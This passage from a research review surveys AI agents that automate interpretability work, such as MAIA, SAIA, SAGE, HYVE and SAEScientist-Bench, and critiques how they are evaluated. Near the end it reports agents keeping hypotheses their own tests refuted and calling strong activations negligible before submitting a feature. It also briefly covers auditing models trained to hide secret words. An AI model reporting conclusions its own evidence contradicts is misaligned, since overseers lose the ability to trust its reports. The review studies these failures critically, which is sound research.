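In place of balanced data, MAIA could generate the missing pairings of breed and environment itself, in nearly the same style as the original images, which would rarely be possible with a real dataset. Stable Diffusion v1.4 had generated the whole dataset, and MAIA's own image tool was Stable Diffusion v1.5. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that these are distinct models, but they are closely related. The prompt listed the four breeds and the environments, though not which went with which, and told MAIA to avoid pictures unlike the training images,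 such as close-ups.

This suggests a simpler baseline that the paper doesn't include. A researcher could use the same generator to make a few hundred pictures of every breed in every environment and retrain the last layer on them. If this worked as well as the balanced images did, the task would not need an agent. An agent should have a greater advantage when nobody knows in advance which backgrounds matter, but MAIA's prompt already listed them.

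### Searching ImageNet categories for biases

In the second application, MAIA examined how ResNet-152 scores ImageNet categories. The user prompt contains a category and instructions to find settings in which its score is relatively high for only part of the category, or relatively low even though the object is present. The prompt also includes a suggestion to look for biases related to gender, ethnicity, context or breed. MAIA then generated pictures of the object in different settings, compared the scores and described the bias.

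On MAIA's project page, Rott Shaham and colleagues illustrate the search for systematic bias with the category "tench", a freshwater fish. A classifier might score a tench higher in an angler's hands than in a pond, and MAIA can test this by generating both scenes. For "flagpole", MAIA found that the classifier behaved uniformly across the images tested.

The flagpole result is hard to interpret because Stable Diffusion has trouble leaving out the flag. If it added a flag to every picture, the scores would be similar whether or not the classifier relies on flags. MAIA can also report biases that the classifier doesn't have, either because the generator drew the object badly in an unusual setting or because MAIA is prompted to "reveal biases", which implies that some exist.

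Rott Shaham and colleagues describe the search as a preliminary demonstration that finds only broad categories of failure. They could not calculate how many biases MAIA missed or how many of its findings were false, because that requires a classifier whose biases are already known.

### SAIA, an agent that tests its own conclusions

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built such classifiers and a new agent to examine them. They presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Three of the seven authors had also worked on MAIA. The agent, SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent), looks for attribute reliance, which means that a model's score for an object depends on some other visual attribute.

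SAIA follows MAIA's loop with a newer backbone, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and better tools. It can edit real photographs as well as generated images. Its API specification includes an example that averages the score over five images generated from the same prompt, which should help with MAIA's tendency to draw conclusions from one or two pictures.

The main addition is a test that SAIA must run once it reaches a conclusion.

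1. A separate language model writes 10 prompts for images that show the object with the suspected attribute, and 10 for images that show it without.
2. An image generator makes the pictures, and the classifier scores them.
3. If the average scores of the two sets differ by enough, SAIA stops. If not, it receives the pictures and scores, proposes new hypotheses and returns to experimenting.

This resembles the predictive test from MAIA's evaluation, except that the agent receives the result and can act on it. Li and colleagues cap the process at 10 rounds, but most runs need only 2 to 4. If no conclusion passes, SAIA returns the one that best matched the classifier's behaviour. A full 10 rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

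Li and colleagues' conference poster shows SAIA examining a suit detector. SAIA first concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings. In the self-test, however, the detector gave some corporate pictures low scores and some pictures from other settings high ones, so SAIA ran more experiments. It then compared men and women in suits and found that the detector scored men higher, a conclusion that passed the self-test.

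### A benchmark with known answers

The benchmark contains 130 artificial classifiers, each made from two existing models. One detects the object, and the other checks for a chosen attribute. For a bird classifier that relies on beaches, the score for an image *x* is

- a random number between 0 and 0.1, if there is no bird;
- *O*(*x*), the object detector's score, if there is a bird on a beach;
- (1 − α) × *O*(*x*), if there is a bird but no beach.

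The parameter α sets the strength of the reliance, but the paper's description of it is ambiguous. The paper calls α the factor that discounts the score, and an appendix passage treats α = 1 as no discount. The poster's formula uses 1 − α, which is consistent with the paper's statement that a higher α means a stronger reliance. With this formula, if the object detector returns 0.80 for a bird away from the beach, the final score is 0.08 at α = 0.9 and 0.40 at α = 0.5.

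The 18 kinds of reliance appear to be on five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as an open umbrella), and the gender or age of a person in the picture. Some classifiers reverse a stereotype, such as a suit detector that gives higher scores to suits worn by women. An agent that guesses from common associations would get these wrong.

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives without self-reflection: a MILAN-style one-shot description of the top-scoring images, a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and backbone, and the best of 10 independent runs of that agent. They generated new images from each conclusion and counted how often the conclusion correctly predicted a high or low score. SAIA's results improved over the rounds and were better than those of all three alternatives at both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

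This measure favours SAIA somewhat, because SAIA keeps revising until its conclusion passes a very similar test. That can't fully explain SAIA's higher score, since the best of the 10 runs was also chosen by its predictive score and still did worse. SAIA's advantage was smaller when GPT-4 read the true description of each classifier and chose the closer of two candidate descriptions. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description in about 59% to 62% of comparisons with each alternative, where 50% would be a tie.

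The difference was larger for classifiers that relied on two attributes. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five classifiers that needed both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but in only one of the five that needed either. The MAIA-style agent never identified both. Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. For example, if SAIA tests for wood and the benches without wood happen not to be on beaches, the wooden benches score higher and SAIA misses the second attribute. Ten classifiers are too few for precise rates, but SAIA seems to test too little as well, though less so than MAIA.

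The image generator can also hide a bias. When Li and colleagues asked for "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always drew a man, which left few women for comparison. To test the effect, they varied how often the generator drew each gender while SAIA examined a tie detector that relies on the wearer being a man. SAIA found this reliance at every ratio, but needed more rounds when the pictures showed mostly men. In another test, they blanked half of the image prompts, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. However, its conclusions were less predictive for the classifiers that reversed a stereotype.

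### Reliances in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and YOLOv8. They used CLIP to measure how well each image matched a caption such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. They used YOLOv8 to detect objects for autonomous driving. SAIA concluded that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and on the angle of view to detect bikers.

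The correct answers for these models are unknown, so the researchers checked the conclusions on real photographs with and without the attribute. The table shows the average scores.

| Model and concept | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
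| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences have the predicted sign, which Li and colleagues regard as strong support. But CLIP's differences shrink to 0.02 for teachers and 0.01 for wine glasses on real photographs, and the table has no margins of error. CLIP's score for a caption matters mainly relative to its scores for other captions, so a drop of 0.02 may or may not change its answer.

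The difference for pedestrians is much larger and could matter for safety, because people also cross roads away from crosswalks. But real photographs also differ in other ways. Pedestrians at a crosswalk may be closer to the camera or easier to see, and either could raise the score. A better test would be to edit the crosswalk out of the same photograph, which SAIA has the tool to do.

Li and colleagues let users decide whether a classifier's reliance on a feature is harmful. A classroom is reasonable evidence that the adult in the picture is a teacher, so using it isn't necessarily a fault.

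### Starting from a description of the task

C2B, the method in *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, CVPR 2025), searches for biases without an agent. It starts from a text description of the classifier's task and a list of its categories. A language model proposes attributes that might matter, such as the shape of a birdhouse, and writes a caption for each variant. C2B then retrieves 20 existing images per caption from a large collection or a web search. The bias score for round birdhouses, for example, is the classifier's accuracy on them minus its average accuracy on birdhouses of other shapes.

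C2B makes a single pass, so unlike SAIA, it cannot revise its proposals based on the results. Its advantage is that it uses existing images and needs no labelled data. Guimard and colleagues also tested it on real classifiers with known biases. They identified these biases from annotated datasets, as accuracy differences of more than 5 points. On a face classifier, C2B found 11% to 12% of the biases and got their direction right, compared with 4.5% for an earlier method that requires labelled data. It reported another 7% to 8% in the wrong direction.

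The results were worse on ImageNet. For a version of ResNet-152, the architecture in MAIA's bias search, C2B found 11.1% of the known biases with the right direction and 12.0% with the wrong one, using images from the large collection. When it detected a known bias, it got the direction right only about half the time. Guimard and colleagues attribute such errors to noisy retrieval and to the broad range of proposals. They add that many proposals match no annotation but may still be correct. For ImageNet classifiers, C2B's output is best treated as hypotheses that an agent could test by editing images.

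## Whether agents that experiment can automate interpretability

The argument behind MAIA applies to language models as well as image models. It has four premises:

1. Understanding part of a model takes hypotheses and controlled tests, which are slow to do by hand.
2. A one-shot label is only a hypothesis, because it comes from a fixed set of examples.
3. Researchers can write the tests as short programs that call standard tools.
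4. A capable language model can choose the tests and interpret their results.

If all four hold, agents could do much of the experimental work of interpretability, on far more components than people could examine. Rott Shaham and colleagues presented MAIA as help for the people who oversee AI systems, and did not conclude that agents could replace researchers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same position on automated interpretability in general. Later studies disagree mainly about whether current models test hypotheses well enough to improve on a one-shot label.

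### How reliable one-shot labels are

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, from text that activated them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested these descriptions in two ways. The observational test checks whether a neuron activates on all text that refers to the described concept, and on no other text. A neuron labelled "days of the week" should activate on "Tuesday" and every other day, but not on "March". The intervention test checks the causal claim that the model uses the neuron to represent the concept. If it does, changing the neuron's activation should change what the model does with the concept.

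Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect. This supports treating one-shot labels as hypotheses, but it doesn't show that more experiments would fix them. Huang and colleagues also question whether neurons are the right thing to describe and whether ordinary language is precise enough to describe them, and an agent could not solve either problem by running more tests.

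The year before MAIA, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced a benchmark called *FIND* (2023) and built an agent that runs experiments on it. The benchmark consists of functions on numbers and text that stand in for parts of a trained network. The agent cannot see a function's code, so it chooses inputs, observes the outputs, and writes a description that the researchers can compare with the true function.

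The agents formed hypotheses and ran experiments to check them, but they failed to explain many functions adequately. They tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. For example, a function that doubles every number except those between 10 and 12 looks like plain doubling unless the agent tests that range. The researchers concluded that agents would need more tools, and MAIA later provided such tools for images.

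### Agents that refine descriptions of features

Three later agents describe SAE features in language models, and all three did better than one-shot labels. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 10 texts that activate a feature most and has GPT-5 propose four explanations. For each explanation, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature, and a program measures whether it does. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another text.

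The one-shot baseline was the method from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, and it also used GPT-5 and the same starting texts. Han and colleagues scored each description on generative accuracy, which is how reliably new text written from it activates the feature, and on predictive accuracy, which is how well it predicts activations on text the agent has not seen. The table averages their results over four layers of each model, with 10 features per layer.

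| Model under study | Generative, one-shot | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE roughly doubles generative accuracy but raises predictive accuracy by only 0.07 on average. This is probably partly because SAGE spends its whole run writing texts to activate the feature, and generative accuracy measures whether such texts succeed. Generative accuracy, like SIEVE's activation rate, can also be high when a description is too narrow. In one case, the one-shot label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and correctly narrowed the description to "can't", but the score would have been high even if SAGE had narrowed it too far. Predictive accuracy is therefore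 the better guide to how much SAGE improves a description.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built InterpAgent, which can search for features related to a topic and explain them. To test an explanation, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. It scores the explanation on seven metrics, looks at the weakest scores and proposes a revision. The baseline is a one-shot description by the same language model. After up to four revisions, they checked whether the baseline or a revision ranked first.

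A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures look stronger than they are, because one baseline is ranked against up to four revisions. If the ranking of all five descriptions were random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. Revisions of the same description tend to resemble each other, so the real chance level is probably lower, but the paper doesn't estimate it. The ranking also uses the same seven metrics that guided the revisions. Comparing the baseline with only the final revision, on new metrics, would be a clearer test.

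Individual cases are more persuasive. For one feature, the one-shot label described knowledge of technology and troubleshooting but missed that the texts were in informal French. All four revisions mentioned the French. Most improvements came in the first or second round, when the agent added a missing condition like this one.

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* focuses on features that are hard to interpret. Its agents form hypotheses, test them on new text and revise them. They predict activations 7.7% more accurately than existing automated methods. One feature seemed opaque to the researchers until an agent found that it activates on words expressing conceptual parallelism. The researchers suggest that some features seem uninterpretable only because people have tried to explain them in a single pass.

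### Six published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against the argument. Three of its eight authors had also worked on MAIA. The team built an agent to explain circuits in language models and found that it did about as well as a one-shot system.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads move information from one token to another, and its MLP layers process each token separately. The best-known circuit lets GPT-2 Small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this behavior to 26 attention heads, which they grouped by role. For example, one group detects the repeated name, and another copies the remaining name to the end. Haklay and colleagues used 18 of these heads, in six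 groups, along with five other circuits from published papers. They gave the agent a list of the components in each circuit and asked it to work out what each component does.

The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and three main tools. One shows which tokens an attention head attends to. Another, the logit lens, translates a component's output into the next words it favours. The third, activation patching, replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measures how the model's prediction changes. Unlike MAIA's image edits, activation patching intervenes inside the network.

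In each round, the agent proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments, including new prompts, to distinguish between them. It made 6,382 tool calls in total, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component. A final step grouped components with similar roles. The one-shot system also used Claude Opus 4.1 and received results from the same tools, but on 10 prompts and 10 randomly chosen replacements. It had to describe each component in a single pass.

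GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the roles in the published paper. Both systems did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the human analyses, and the agent had no consistent advantage. Haklay and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring has three problems.

**The published answers may be wrong or incomplete.** One paper describes a head in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 general texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Another paper assigns 40 heads to a group that fetches the correct object in sentences about objects in boxes. On 500 examples, these heads attended most to the correct object between 2% and 90% of the time, depending on the head.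 An agent graded against the published answers would lose marks for describing some of these heads correctly.

**The score does not measure how a system reached its answer.** The agent tested whether a head that picks out the recipient of a gift also works with other verbs, or with companies instead of people. The one-shot system could not run these tests, but it receives the same credit if its description matches the published role.

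**The models may be able to answer without experiments.** When asked without running any, Claude listed the heads in the Mary and John circuit and their roles. For the boxes task, it did not recall the paper but guessed a similar mechanism. If both systems can recall or guess much of the answer, experiments can make little difference to the score.

To find out how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the Mary and John circuit. They replaced each result with

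(1 − α) × *original result* + α × *shuffled result*,

so α = 0 leaves the data intact and α = 1 makes them meaningless. Accuracy fell substantially for both systems once α exceeded 0.7, so neither was simply reciting the paper. Below that level accuracy barely changed. The systems may have found the real pattern despite the noise, or memory may have filled the gaps, and this test can't distinguish the two.

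They also devised a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The test swaps the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on (OV). The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's predictions for the next token. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The average over all heads lies between −1 and 1. These are the scores for the Mary and John circuit.

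| Grouping | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 | |
| One-shot system | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Agent | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Published paper | 0.21 | |

The agent's average is higher here, but the scores vary by about 0.1 between runs. Across the five circuits that Haklay and colleagues tested this way, the agent had the higher average on two and the one-shot system on three. The swap test therefore agrees with the comparison to published answers, although it evaluates only how a system groups the heads, not whether it describes the groups correctly.

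### Why iteration helped with features but not with circuits

The baselines differ in how much evidence they use. The one-shot labels for SAE features, like MILAN's labels for neurons, come only from examples with high activations, so an agent can improve them with a single well-chosen counterexample, such as "won't". Haklay and colleagues' one-shot system already has the results of causal experiments, so comparing an agent with it tests whether the agent chooses experiments better than random selection does, which is a harder standard to meet.

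The scores also measure different things. SAGE's narrower description counts as an improvement because it predicts activations better. In the circuit study, a description only has to be closer to the right published role than to the one to six others, so a vague description may pass as easily as a precise one.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids doubtful or memorised answers by using 84 circuits in small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, such as computing what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The paper's agent, HYVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervening on it. If the test refutes the proposal, HYVE tries again, up to three times.

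When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, HYVE identified the circuit's overall task less often with every backbone model. Accuracy fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by only 3 points with GPT-5.4 and 1 point with a smaller Qwen model. Testing can help with circuits too, when the researchers know the right answer and the backbone model is capable enough.

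The gain with GPT-5.4 was small because its code often failed to run. It designed the soundest tests of the four models, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed stages. It identified the task in 77% of cases, the same rate as HYVE with the same Claude model. But it ran a causal experiment on only 15 circuits, and for 4 it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. This supports Haklay and colleagues' objection to scoring only the final answer.

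Models that did well on the small circuits did not always do well on an ordinary language model. Khan and colleagues tried HYVE on a 10-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude described 8 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini, which had the highest task accuracy on the small circuits, described only 1 correctly, because it often treated a signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it.

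### Whether tools for reading activations help agents

An agent can also study a language model from the outside, by changing the prompt and seeing how the answers change. Tools that read activations are worth using only if they give the agent information that it doesn't get from prompting.

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) introduces HARP, an agent that interprets an activation by looking up similar ones. Its database holds 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the surrounding text. HARP retrieves the closest matches, guesses the concept they share, subtracts that concept from the activation and searches again for matches to what remains. The paper compares HARP with SAEs and with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

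HARP was best at distinguishing text about a concept from closely related text, scoring 0.86 against 0.76 for the oracle and 0.69 for the SAE, where guessing gives 0.5. It was also best at detecting which gender a model had been trained to assume its user was. But when models were trained to hide a secret word, the oracle found the word or a related one 80% of the time and HARP 73%, although the paper's abstract claims that HARP did better at eliciting secrets. HARP used a single database search for this task, so repeated experiments did not contribute to its score.

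These results suggest that an agent with a database and simple arithmetic can do about as well as tools that require extensive training. Every method compared had to work from activations, so the results don't show that access to activations gives an agent an advantage. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for studying a model's internals, such as activation oracles, have given interpretability agents no clear gains over studying behaviour alone.

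Two other studies had similar results. *Pando* (2026) trained language models to make decisions by a hidden rule, then asked agents to predict the decisions on new inputs. All the agents saw the same ten inputs and answers, and some also received the output of an internal tool. *Pando* describes its results as negative, even though the setting was simpler than a real audit. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), agents could make up to five calls to an internal tool before answering questions about a model's behaviour. Activation oracles trained on more data did no better than the released versions.

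The quality of the tools may be part of the explanation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that current oracles invent details and give vague answers, and that the paper's changes made them more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. An agent that relies on an oracle has to test the oracle's answers as well as its own hypotheses.

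### Finding the feature for a given concept

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, reversed the usual task. They gave an agent a concept, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms, and asked it to find the best match among 131,072 SAE features in one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent wrote texts with and without the concept, measured which features activated, and submitted one. The researchers compared it with a reference feature that experts had selected, using three scores:

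- **Rank** measures how strongly the feature activates on the concept compared with all other features. The reference scores 100 by definition.
- **Selectivity** measures how well its activation separates text with the concept from similar and unrelated text.
- **Steering** measures how much more the model writes about the concept, or in the language, when the researchers add the feature's direction to its activations.

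| Score | Best of 10 agents | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 75.4 | 100.0 |
| Selectivity | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| **Overall** | 65.8 | 85.6 |

A different model led on each score, and Kimi K3 had the best overall result, just ahead of Claude Opus 5. The agents came close to the experts on selectivity but were far behind on steering. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to find features with a causal effect. But the agents could only measure activations during their search, so they could not test steering before submitting a feature. Some of the reference features also came from a public list of features for steering. A fairer test would let the agents steer the model themselves.

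The agents' mistakes with the measurements they did have are more telling. Two agents designed experiments that could refute their hypotheses, then kept the hypotheses when the results refuted them. Claude Opus 5 wrote sensible tests for Portuguese, using the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but submitted a feature that activated more on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 looked for a feature for clinical symptoms and tested its candidate on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. The feature activated strongly (70.25), but GLM-5.2 called the response negligible and submitted the feature.

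Agents sometimes succeed at this step. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a feature for cats, it found one that activated on sentences about cats but even more strongly on "Copycat killer". It correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat", so it rejected that feature and chose the experts' feature.

Tan and colleagues could identify these errors because they had reference features and test texts that the agents never saw. Researchers who study a new model usually have neither, so they could fail to notice that an agent based a confident report on a misread number. Barez and colleagues recommend that experts check a random sample of an agent's explanations, such as 5%, and that researchers also test the agent on components whose roles they already know. Khan and colleagues add that agents should keep failed and incomplete experiments visible, so a reviewer can see which explanations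 passed a causal test.
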